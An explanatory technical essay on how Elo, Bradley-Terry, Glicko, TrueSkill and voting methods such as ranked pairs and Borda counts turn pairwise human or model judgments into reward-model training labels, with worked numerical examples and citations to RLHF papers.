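# How the choice of rating system changes reward-model training labels: Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and TrueSkill

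## Pairwise judgments, reward models and ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks by giving each response a single score, and then use the scores to adjust the language model. The reward model learns from preference labels, each of which records that one response ("chosen") is better than another ("rejected") for the same prompt.

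Labels are easy to make when one person has judged one pair, but harder when a prompt has six responses or when three annotators split two to one on the same pair. One way to combine the votes is to use a rating system, a rule that turns the results of pairwise comparisons into one number per item. Four well-known rating systems are Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and TrueSkill. They can rank responses differently from the same votes, which changes the labels.

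### Why people compare instead of scoring

The obvious alternative to pairwise judgments is to ask for a mark out of ten. Food scientists had tried this by the early 1950s, and *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953) describes the problems. Some tasters spread their scores over the whole scale while others used only part of it, and two tasters with equally wide ranges could still centre them in different places. A sample's score also depended on which other samples were tasted with it. Bradley quotes a complaint that the numerical scale is a "rubber yardstick", because two samples that scored far apart by themselves scored closer together once a third, better sample was added.

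A comparison avoids most of this, because the taster only has to say which of two samples is better. But it doesn't record how large the difference is. Bradley acknowledged this, but thought that when differences are small and hard to detect, a score can suggest more precision than the taster's judgment had.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. In some domains, they found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores and just as useful for learning. Comparisons also suit language models because people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at defining it (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). Some tasks need no human judge. In mathematics,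 for example, a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### What a record of comparisons contains

A log for one prompt might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Prompt | First response | Second response | Preferred | Annotator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the sky blue? | A | B | A | 1 | 09:14 |
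| Why is the sky blue? | B | C | B | 1 | 09:16 |
| Why is the sky blue? | A | B | B | 2 | 11:40 |
| Why is the sky blue? | A | C | tie | 3 | 15:05 |

Projects differ in how much of this they keep. Christiano and colleagues stored the two clips and a pair of weights, with all the weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the person found them equally good. They dropped pairs that the person could not compare. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let crowdworkers express how strongly they preferred a response. They discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference and treated the rest as plain wins of equal weight, so their data has no ties.

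The last two columns matter because Elo's result depends on the order in which votes arrive, and because without knowing who voted, you can't tell whether a split vote came from one careless person or two people who want different things. Splits are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues report average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

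### The reward model and its loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a different ending. Instead of a layer that predicts the next word, it has a small layer that turns the network's internal state into one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. For each preference label, training tries to reduce the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

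The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response. Suppose the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one. Then σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% preference, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. (The 73% agreement among OpenAI's labelers is a different quantity. If every pair split the labelers in the same proportion, two of them would agree 73% of the time when the split was about 84 to 16, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.6.)

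If the label is reversed and the scores stay the same, the gap becomes −1 and the loss rises to 1.31. The adjustment to the scores also reverses direction. Its strength depends on the slope of the loss, which is 0.27 with the original label and 0.73 with the reversed one. The reversed label, which contradicts the model's current scores, therefore has nearly three times as strong an effect on them as the original label, which agrees with them.

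The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 means little by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the responses written by their labelers averaged zero. The formula also treats the preference as nearly certain when the difference is large enough, which overestimates how reliable human judges are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

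Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used one named PPO (proximal policy optimization), and subtracted a penalty as the language model drifted from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal end point of this kind of training:

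$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π is the probability that the language model gives response y, and β sets how strongly training favours high reward. A score gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring response over the other by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 148 at β = 5. Mistakes that look minor in the reward model can therefore become large in the language model, as Halpern and colleagues warn.

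### Where the four rating systems came from

Bradley-Terry is the oldest. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, for experiments in which people compare things that have no natural measuring scale. They were not quite first: Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo, who proposed the same model in 1929 while thinking about chess competitions. Each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability

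$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

Substituting p = eʳ for each strength turns the right-hand side into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), the expression inside the reward-model loss. A standard reward model is therefore a Bradley-Terry model in which a network supplies the strengths.

In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, each judging every pair five times. The first taster preferred diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven of ten, more often than either of the other diets. Pooling the votes puts diet 2 first with 12 wins out of 20 and diet 1 last with 8. Bradley's analysis attributed most of the variation to disagreement between the tasters. The pooled ratings don't record this disagreement, so a reward model trained on labels from them could not recover it.

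Arpad Elo developed the Elo rating system in 1959 to rate chess players, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. It adjusts both players' ratings after each game. Mark Glickman created Glicko in 1995, according to *Skill Issues* (2024), a comparison of rating systems for the shooting game Counter-Strike. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), which presents a later version, Glickman says Elo's fundamental weakness is that it treats every rating as equally precise, regardless of how many games it is based on. Glicko addresses this by giving each player a second number, the rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is.

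Herbrich, Minka and Graepel (2006) developed TrueSkill at Microsoft to find evenly matched opponents for players on Xbox Live, where a game may involve teams or eight people all playing against each other, and may end in a draw. The system also keeps a mean and a measure of uncertainty for each player. They list three uses for a skill rating: matching opponents, giving players and the public something to follow, and deciding who qualifies for a tournament.

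That list does not include choosing between two paragraphs of text. Of the four systems, Bradley-Terry had the original use closest to labelling, with subjective judges and items that stay the same from one tasting to the next. A written response also stays the same, whereas chess players improve and decline.

### One scale in two units

An Elo rating of 1,600 and a reward score of 0.4 look like different sorts of thing, but the scales differ only in their units. In the form of Elo now in common use, a player with rating Rᵢ beats a player with rating Rⱼ with probability

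$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The difference between two reward-model scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30. So 400 Elo points equal 2.30 units of reward, or about 174 Elo points per unit.

| Reward gap | Elo gap | Odds | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
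| 0.58 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 1 | 174 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 1.15 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 2.30 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Christiano and colleagues drew the analogy with Elo points in 2017, and Bai and colleagues print the factor of 174. (The win-fraction formula beside it lacks a minus sign in the exponent, if one counts the gap as the preferred model's rating minus the other's.)

Changing the units of the ratings doesn't change the order of the responses, so it cannot turn a chosen response into a rejected one. The units matter only when training uses the rating values themselves. For example, an Elo gap of 174 means a 73% preference and should enter the logistic function as 1. Entering it as 174 would give a preference of almost 100%.

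TrueSkill fits the table less exactly because it uses the normal curve, as Elo's original version did, while Bradley-Terry uses the logistic. Bradley reports that the two curves give very similar results, and cites a test on typewriter carbon papers. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, treats Elo, batch fitting and Bayesian fitting as three ways to estimate the same Bradley-Terry scores. If so, the rating systems define scores in largely the same way, and most of the differences between their results must come from how they estimate those scores.

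### Rating models and rating responses

Most people who encounter Elo scores in AI see them on leaderboards that rate whole language models. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), for instance, visitors see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. In a similar in-house comparison by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and picked a reply at each turn, and the researchers fitted Elo scores to the win rates. They scored single responses with the reward model and described the two kinds of score as conceptually interchangeable.

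That is right about the units, but a leaderboard rates models rather than individual responses. A model's rating averages over every prompt on which it has competed. By the table above, a model 200 points behind another still writes the preferred response about one time in four, so the leaderboard does not reliably show which of two particular responses should be labelled "chosen". That label requires votes on the responses themselves. Ratings computed from such votes, for responses to a single prompt, produce labels directly.

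The two uses also differ greatly in how much data supports each number. The last batch of Anthropic's helpfulness data contained 22,000 comparisons. If they had been spread evenly over five models, each model would have had about 8,800, enough to estimate a win rate near 50% with a standard error of roughly half a percentage point. A leaderboard can also keep collecting comparisons, because a model can answer new prompts indefinitely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using TrueSkill's uncertainty estimate to find the models that need more evaluation data.

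Each response belongs to one prompt, and every extra judgment of it costs money. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs but only 3 to 8 comparisons per response. Eight independent comparisons would leave a standard error of about 18 percentage points on a win rate near 50%, and these were not independent because they came from a single ranking. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons into the training data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in one pass.

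In Anthropic's main interface, the crowdworker saw only two responses and picked one, so each response had one rival and one vote. A rating system can't add anything there, because the vote is already the label. It also can't add anything to a single labeler's full ranking, because the order is already complete. Rating systems matter when people judge several responses to a prompt in pairs, and either more than one annotator votes or some pairs are missing.

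## Where a rating enters the making of a label

A project may never compute a rating, even when several annotators vote and some pairs are missing. Five common routes lead from judgments to a training target, and the rating system influences each differently.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Can the rating system change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | Every judged pair | The same pairs, as preference labels | No, because nobody computes a separate rating |
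| Merging | Several annotators' rankings of the same responses | One consensus ranking, with a label for each pair in it | Yes, where annotators disagree |
| Top and bottom | Ratings of all the responses to a prompt | One label, best over worst | Only if it changes which response is best or worst |
| Rating as target | Ratings of all the responses to a prompt | A number for each response | Yes, even if the order stays the same |
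| Choosing the next pair | Ratings so far | The next pair to judge | Yes, because it affects which judgments exist |

### Training directly on the pairs

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model directly on pairs. Shuffling the pairs made the model overfit, because the same response could be used in up to eight separate updates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that the researchers instead put all the pairs from one prompt into a single training step and averaged their losses, so the network processes each response only once per step. Lambert notes that averaging also keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the loss. Without it, a prompt with nine responses (36 pairs) would count six times as much as a prompt with four (6 pairs).

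Training a reward model is itself a Bradley-Terry fit, so nobody rates the responses beforehand. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gives each response its own strength, estimated only from the comparisons for that prompt. A reward model instead calculates each response's score from its text, using the same network weights for every prompt. If labelers on hundreds of prompts mark down responses that ignore part of the question, the score of another such response will tend to fall too, even if nobody has compared it with anything.

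In *LCES* (2025), a study of automated essay marking, GPT-4o compared pairs of essays, and the researchers turned its choices into marks using Elo, Bradley-Terry or RankNet. RankNet is a neural network that scores each text and learns from pairs, much as a reward model does. Its marks were the most accurate at every data size tested, from 50 comparisons to 10,000, probably because it can use the wording of the essays, while the other two methods use only the comparison results.

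Direct training can also preserve a split vote. Suppose two annotators prefer A to B and a third prefers B. If all three labels go into the training data, the loss for that pair is lowest when the model predicts a two-thirds preference for A, which is a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69. In InstructGPT, most comparisons had no split to preserve because, to save money, only one contractor labelled each.

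The approach is still in use. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) describes a family of rerankers for online shopping, which score each search result for a query much as a reward model scores each response to a prompt. Training starts with judged pairs, and later stages include distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

### "Elo scores" without Elo updates

Some early papers on reward models mention Elo, though they didn't involve a chess-style tournament. Christiano and colleagues only drew an analogy to it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, went further and stated that the reward "represents an Elo score".

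In chess, Elo is an update rule. After each game, player a's rating changes as follows:

$$R_a' = R_a + K(S - P)$$

Here S is the result (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), P is the win probability calculated from the old ratings, and K is the K-factor, a constant that limits how far one game can move a rating. The next game starts from the new ratings, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games.

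Nakano and colleagues trained a network on about 16,000 comparisons, using the comparisons themselves as labels. They used the cross-entropy loss, which for a clear preference is the Bradley-Terry loss given earlier. They used "Elo score" to describe the scale of the rewards, on which the difference between two rewards equals the log odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of loss and named Bradley-Terry as the model behind it.

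Elo and reward-model training are easy to confuse because they make similar corrections. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each answer. If the model scores one of the tied answers 1 higher than the other, it predicts a 73% preference, and the slope of the loss is 0.73 − 0.5 = 0.23. Elo's S − P has the same size when a player with an expected score of 73% draws. But Elo applies its correction directly to the two players' stored ratings, while training stores no rating for any answer and instead changes network weights that affect every answer. The order of the training examples can still make some difference to the network.

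Recent papers use "Elo" in both senses. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) rates language models with real Elo updates, then also fits a Bradley-Terry model because the Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. The quickest way to tell which sense a paper uses is usually to check for a K-factor or an update formula.

### Merging several rankings into one

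OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, in which more than 13,000 people wrote and ranked messages in 35 languages. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) argue that people's preferences vary too much to rely on a single ranker. They therefore collected several rankings of each set of replies (three, in the settings they list) and merged them using ranked pairs, a voting method that T. N. Tideman published in 1987.

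In their example, two people rank three replies A, B, C and one person ranks them B, A, C. The method works like this:

1. Count the votes on each pair. A beats C by 3–0, B beats C by 3–0, and A beats B by 2–1.
2. Sort these wins from strongest to weakest. The two unanimous wins come first, then A's win over B.
3. Go down the list, drawing an arrow from each winner to the loser. Skip any arrow that would complete a cycle. Here there are none to skip.
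4. Find the reply that no arrow points to, put it next in the final ranking, remove it and repeat. This gives A, then B, then C.

Kilcher and colleagues then split the merged ranking into all its pairs and trained on them with InstructGPT's averaged loss. This step discards the vote margins. A's 2–1 win over B and its 3–0 win over C become two labels of equal weight, and the one vote for B over A is dropped. Training directly on the original rankings would have used nine labels, including that one.

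Skipping an arrow loses more information. Suppose seven people vote: three rank the replies A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5–2, B beats C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3. Ranked pairs draws the first two arrows and skips the third, so the final order is A, B, C. The training label then puts A over C, although four of the seven people preferred C.

This may have been rare in OpenAssistant. The published settings allow at most two replies per message, and with two replies ranked pairs is simply a majority vote. (The settings varied during the project, so some messages may have had more.)

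A rating system could do the merging instead, with different results. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary pentathlon in which competitor C beats each of the others in most events, and A beats only B in most events. Elo gives A and C the same rating. Ranked pairs puts C first, as it does with any candidate that beats every other by majority. If the competitors were responses and the events were annotators, ranked pairs would label C as chosen over A, while Elo would leave them tied.

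### Keeping only the top and the bottom

Some projects rate every response to a prompt, then keep only the best as "chosen" and the worst as "rejected". *Are You Sure?* (Devine, 2024) collected answers from seven language models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages. GPT-4 ranked the seven answers to each prompt five times, with the answers shuffled each time. Devine summed each answer's Borda counts, which award points by rank, and kept the answers with the highest and lowest totals, breaking ties at random.

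Seven answers form 21 pairs, and this method keeps only the pair made of the top and bottom answers. Reordering the five in the middle therefore doesn't affect the training data, but the choice of rating method can change which answers come first and last. For example, if three rankings order the answers A, B, C and two order them B, C, A, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, then B gets 12 points, A gets 11 and C gets 7, so the label is B over C. Ranked pairs would have chosen A, which beats each of the others in three of the five rankings.

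The label also doesn't record how far apart the two responses were, but the loss can include that difference. *UltraFeedback* (2023) adds a margin to the reward model's loss, based on the difference between the two responses' annotated scores and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The chosen response then has to outscore the rejected one by more to achieve the same loss. With a margin of 0.5, for example, a reward gap of 1 gives the same loss as a gap of 0.5 would without the margin. If the margin comes from a rating, two rating systems that rank the responses in the same order can still produce different margins, and so train the reward model differently.

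Uncertainty is also lost, and Devine's repeated rankings show how much there can be. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first in all five rankings, and only 20.2% of the bottom answers came last in all five. Devine therefore measured how well the five rankings for each prompt agreed. Training on only the prompts with more consistent rankings improved the model in most of the languages tested.

This filter checks whether GPT-4 ranks the answers consistently, so a consistent bias would pass. GPT-4's own answers averaged 26.8 points out of 35, more than any other model's. They may well have been the best, but rankings by GPT-4 alone can't rule out favouritism. The filter also measures agreement over all seven places, although only the top and bottom matter for the label. Devine suggests that checking those two directly might work better.

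### Using the rating itself as the target

A project can also skip the labels and train on the ratings. Pipitone, Houir Alami and colleagues (2025) did this in *zELO* for search rerankers at the company ZeroEntropy. They started with 112,000 queries and up to 100 documents for each.

Three large language models first compared one random pair of documents per query. This was expensive, so Pipitone and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the combined verdicts and used it for the bulk of the comparisons. For each query they arranged the 100 documents in four random cycles and compared neighbours, so that every document took part in eight comparisons. That makes 400 comparisons. (The paper calls this 0.4% of the total, but there are 4,950 possible pairs, so it is about 8%.)

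They then fitted one score per document to all 400 results at once. The paper calls these scores "Elos", but, as in *WebGPT*, there is no K-factor and no sequence of updates. Pipitone and colleagues first set out the Bradley-Terry version, then switched to a Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal curve:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1 + \operatorname{erf}(s_i - s_j)}{2}$$

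Here s is a document's score and erf is the error function, which gives the area under a normal curve. They chose this version because it fitted their data better. Finally, they trained the reranker to output the scores by minimising the squared difference between its output and those scores.

The change of curve would have mattered little if Pipitone and colleagues had only wanted labels, but they trained the reranker with squared error, so the exact value of every score matters. The zero point also matters, though it cancels out in the pairwise loss. They made the scores for each query add up to zero, so a mediocre document can score high among bad documents and low among good ones. The reranker has to learn these scores as if they meant the same thing for every query.

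The fitted score also hides contradictions between comparisons. A document that won a direct comparison but did worse in others may still score below its opponent, and the reranker's training target does not include the direct result. The target also omits how reliable each judge was. For a later model, ZeroEntropy estimates the reliability of each language model that judges the documents and weights its verdicts accordingly.

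In their own tests, Pipitone and colleagues' rerankers beat several commercial ones. Later results depend heavily on the judge. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compares 18 search systems on two years of a standard test. Its own metric, based on a language model's judgments, ranks ZeroEntropy's later model first in both years, but relevance labels from the US standards agency NIST rank it 14th and 9th. A reranker trained on language models' preferences may do well when language models judge it. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* guards against this by keeping one family of judge models out of training and using it for the final evaluation.

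Ratings can also serve as rewards during language model training. In *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), a language model writes eight responses to a prompt, and each response is matched against four random opponents from the group. A judge model picks the winner of each match, with no ties allowed, and the resulting Elo ratings become the rewards. Because the other seven responses can also draw it as an opponent, a response may play anywhere from four to eleven matches. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each reward with the group's average. In its usual form, it also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which removes the scale of the ratings but preserves their relative spacing.

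The same paper also trains a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. The judge labels the preferred response in each pair, so no rating is needed. Ratings made little difference in picking the best of several answers to a mathematics problem. Elo was only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points more accurate than a knockout tournament, which needs just seven comparisons for eight answers.

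### Choosing the next pair to judge

Finally, ratings can affect the training data before anyone labels it. If judgments are expensive, it seems sensible to collect them for pairs of responses whose current ratings are close, since those winners are hardest to predict. Changing the rating system may then change which pairs people judge, even if the reward model is later trained directly on their votes.

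The drawback of this approach is that some pairs are never judged, and it may not reduce the number of comparisons needed. Pipitone and colleagues tried favouring pairs of documents with similar current scores, but their random cycles reached accurate scores with fewer comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used a related method, choosing the pairs of video clips on which several reward models disagreed most, but it made the results worse in some tasks.

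## Bradley-Terry: fitting all the judgments at once

A Bradley-Terry fit takes all the votes on one prompt's responses together and finds the scores that make those votes most likely. Suppose ten annotators rank three responses:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 4 | B | C | A |

Each ranking contains three pairwise votes, so there are 30 in all. A beats both B and C by 6–4, and B beats C by 9–1. Although most annotators prefer A in each of its pairings, the Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, and a label made from the fit would record B as chosen over A.

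### Expected wins equal actual wins

Let w_ij be the number of votes for response i over response j, and let rᵢ be the score of response i. If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the separate win probabilities. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is a sum:

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

This is the reward-model loss with its sign reversed, added up over the votes, except that here every response has its own free score. At the best scores, a small change to any one of them no longer raises the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to rᵢ to zero gives

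$$\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\, \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$$

The left side is the number of votes that response i won. The right side is the number it should win on average, given the scores. The fit is finished when the two are equal for every response.

In the example, A has 12 wins, B has 13 and C has 5. The scores that match these totals are 0.29 for A, 0.44 for B and −0.73 for C (with the average set to zero).

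| Pair | Actual votes | Votes expected from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6–4 | 4.6–5.4 |
| A against C | 6–4 | 7.4–2.6 |
| B against C | 9–1 | 7.6–2.4 |

A's expected wins are 4.6 + 7.4 = 12, as required. But the expected wins don't match the actual wins for any of the three pairs, and between A and B, the fitted scores favor the one that lost most of the judgments.

No general formula gives the scores directly, so software finds them by repetition. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, works with the strengths p = eʳ and updates them one at a time:

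$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, p_j/(p_i + p_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(p_i + p_j)}$$

The top line adds up response i's wins, and a win over a strong opponent counts for more. The bottom line adds up its losses, and a loss to a strong opponent counts for less. Every strength starts at 1. A has 12 wins and 8 losses, each with a weight of one half, so its strength becomes 6/4 = 1.5. B's update uses that new value and gives 2.38, and C's then gives 0.61. After three rounds, every score gap is within 0.01 of its final value. Newman proves that this method reaches the same answer as Zermelo's 1929 method and found that it was over a hundred times faster in some cases, though the difference hardly matters with only three responses.

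The order of the votes doesn't affect Bradley-Terry ratings, because the log-likelihood being maximized is a sum over votes, which is the same in any order. A project using this method therefore doesn't need to keep the time of each vote, as it would with Elo, which updates ratings one vote at a time.

Once the number of votes on each pair is fixed, the scores depend only on each response's total wins. Suppose A had instead lost to B 4–6 and beaten C 8–2, while B had beaten C 7–3. The totals for A, B and C would still be 12, 13 and 5, so the scores would be the same, even though the result between A and B would be reversed.

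### When the fit has no finite answer

*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives a simple example of the fit failing, in which A beats B five times out of five. If p is A's chance of winning, the likelihood is proportional to p⁵, which is largest at p = 1. The logistic function reaches 1 only when the score gap is infinite, so the fit gives A a score of plus infinity and B a score of minus infinity. These scores imply that B could never win, which five losses are too few to show.

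Any undefeated response causes this problem, and so can a group of responses that has never lost to the rest. If A and B have each beaten the other at least once, but both have always beaten C and D, the gap between the two pairs grows without limit. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957. A unique finite answer exists if and only if, however you divide the responses into two groups, some response in the first has beaten some response in the second. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) says more loosely that no item or group of items should overwhelm the others.

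Missing comparisons are another cause. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, adding 5 to the scores of both A and B leaves every predicted vote unchanged. The votes therefore provide no basis for labeling A above C or C above A.

Leaderboards can usually avoid these failures by collecting more votes, but that often isn't possible for a single prompt. Three responses with one vote on each pair have eight possible sets of results. Six of them form a consistent order, so the top response is undefeated and the fit fails. The other two are cycles, in which every response has one win and one loss, so the fit works but gives all three the same score. The fit always fails on a full ranking by one labeler, because the top-ranked response never loses.

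The data for reward models is often sparser still. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares it with a chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models had more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches each. A response in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses have N/2 comparisons. No comparison then links one pair to another, and one response in each pair is undefeated. Fitting a separate score for each response is impractical with so little data, but a reward model can still learn because the same network produces all the scores.

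### Adding imaginary votes

The usual fix is to add a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing any votes. Newman assumes that a response's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as giving each response one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent whose score is fixed at 0.

Glickman calls this opponent a phantom player and gives the imaginary results an adjustable weight, ρ. With ρ = 1, A's five straight wins produce scores of 1.10 for A and −1.10 for B. These scores give A a 90% chance of winning again, compared with 74% after only one win.

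There are two close relatives of this method. A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple λ of the squared scores from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to a prior shaped like a normal curve. Pseudo-games add a small number δ of imaginary wins in each direction to every pair of responses. To choose δ, Glickman suggests asking how likely A should be to win again if all you know is that it has beaten B once. If the answer is q, then

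$$\delta = \frac{1-q}{2q-1}$$

so an answer of 75% means δ = 0.5, and 99% means δ of about 0.01.

When the score gaps are small, pseudo-games act like a ridge penalty with λ = δJ/4, where J is the number of responses, so the same δ pulls the scores together more than twice as strongly on a prompt with nine responses as on one with four. That is reasonable if each response on the larger prompt also has more real votes, but probably too strong if it doesn't. The phantom player's pull is about ρ/4 regardless of the number of responses. Glickman tried all three methods on the 2025 Major League Baseball season and got very similar team strengths after tuning.

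*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, by Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), shows that with a normal-curve prior there is always exactly one finite set of scores. It also shows that winning more comparisons never lowers a response's score, and that one new judgment, such as a misclick, can move the scores by only a limited amount.

The strength of the prior can still change a label. Suppose A beat C in A's only comparison, while B beat C nine times out of ten. Without a prior, A's score is infinite, so A ranks above B. With a phantom player at ρ = 1, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.71, so B ranks above A. That order seems more sensible to me than trusting a single vote, but a weak enough prior would rank A above B again.

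A prior also puts disconnected groups on a common scale by assuming that they are about equally good on average. If A beats B once and C beats D once, ρ = 1 gives A and C scores of 0.53, and B and D scores of −0.53. A label of A over D would then come from the prior as much as from the votes, since nobody compared A or B with C or D.

Glickman also suggests setting the strength by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to some of the votes and testing it on the rest. He warns that very small datasets may not support a stable choice. One prompt will usually have too few votes, so a project would probably have to choose a single setting using votes from many prompts.

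### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

A response's Borda score is the average share of votes it wins against the other candidates. In the ten-annotator example, B's is 13/20, or 65%, against 60% for A and 25% for C. When annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is always the order of the Borda scores. (Uneven sampling of pairs can break the link.)

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose every pair gets m votes, and let Wᵢ be the total wins of response i. The condition for the best scores becomes

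$$W_i = m \sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Now add m/2 to both sides. Because σ(0) = 1/2, this is the same as including the missing term j = i on the right:

$$W_i + \frac{m}{2} = m \sum_{j} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = f(r_i), \qquad f(t) = m \sum_j \sigma(t - r_j)$$

The function f is the same for every response, and it always increases with t. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has more wins. Since every response appears in the same number of votes, more wins also means a higher Borda score.

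This is Theorem 1 in the survey by Halpern and colleagues. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. A real network cannot adjust each score separately, so it will follow the Borda order only approximately.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this result to Zermelo in 1929, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. Those early versions assumed that the votes came from a Bradley-Terry model. According to the survey, the statement closest to its own appears in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009), and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2024.

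The proof above uses only the condition for the best scores, so it doesn't need the early assumption and holds even when no set of scores could reproduce the way people voted. It also holds after the usual repairs, because a phantom player or ridge penalty adds the same increasing function of the score for every response, and pseudo-games keep the number of votes per pair equal. But it does need the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Pipitone and colleagues used for their search rerankers, the order can depend on more than the win totals.

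A project with full rankings from every annotator can therefore get the order by counting wins, without fitting a model. The points-by-rank method that Devine used gives the same order, because each place higher in a ranking is one more pairwise win.

### Taking a majority vote first

Before training, some projects replace all the votes on a pair with a single label for the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues list several prominent examples and say that this practice treats the information in a split vote as noise.

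The theorem also applies to these new labels. Each pair now has one vote, so a response's total wins are the number of other candidates it beats by majority, which is its Copeland score. The fitted order is therefore the Copeland order, as *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also shows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes won, out of 20 | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| Majorities won, out of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

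Fitting all the votes puts B first, and taking majorities first puts A first. No annotator has changed a judgment. If the project keeps only the best and worst responses, its label changes from B over C to A over C. If it keeps every pair from the final ranking, only the label between A and B is reversed. (A is undefeated after the majority vote, so its score is infinite without a prior. With ρ = 1, the scores are 0.91, 0 and −0.91.)

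Training directly on all 30 votes doesn't avoid the issue. Six of the ten unaltered labels for A and B favour A, but if the network could score each response freely, the loss would still be lowest with B above A.

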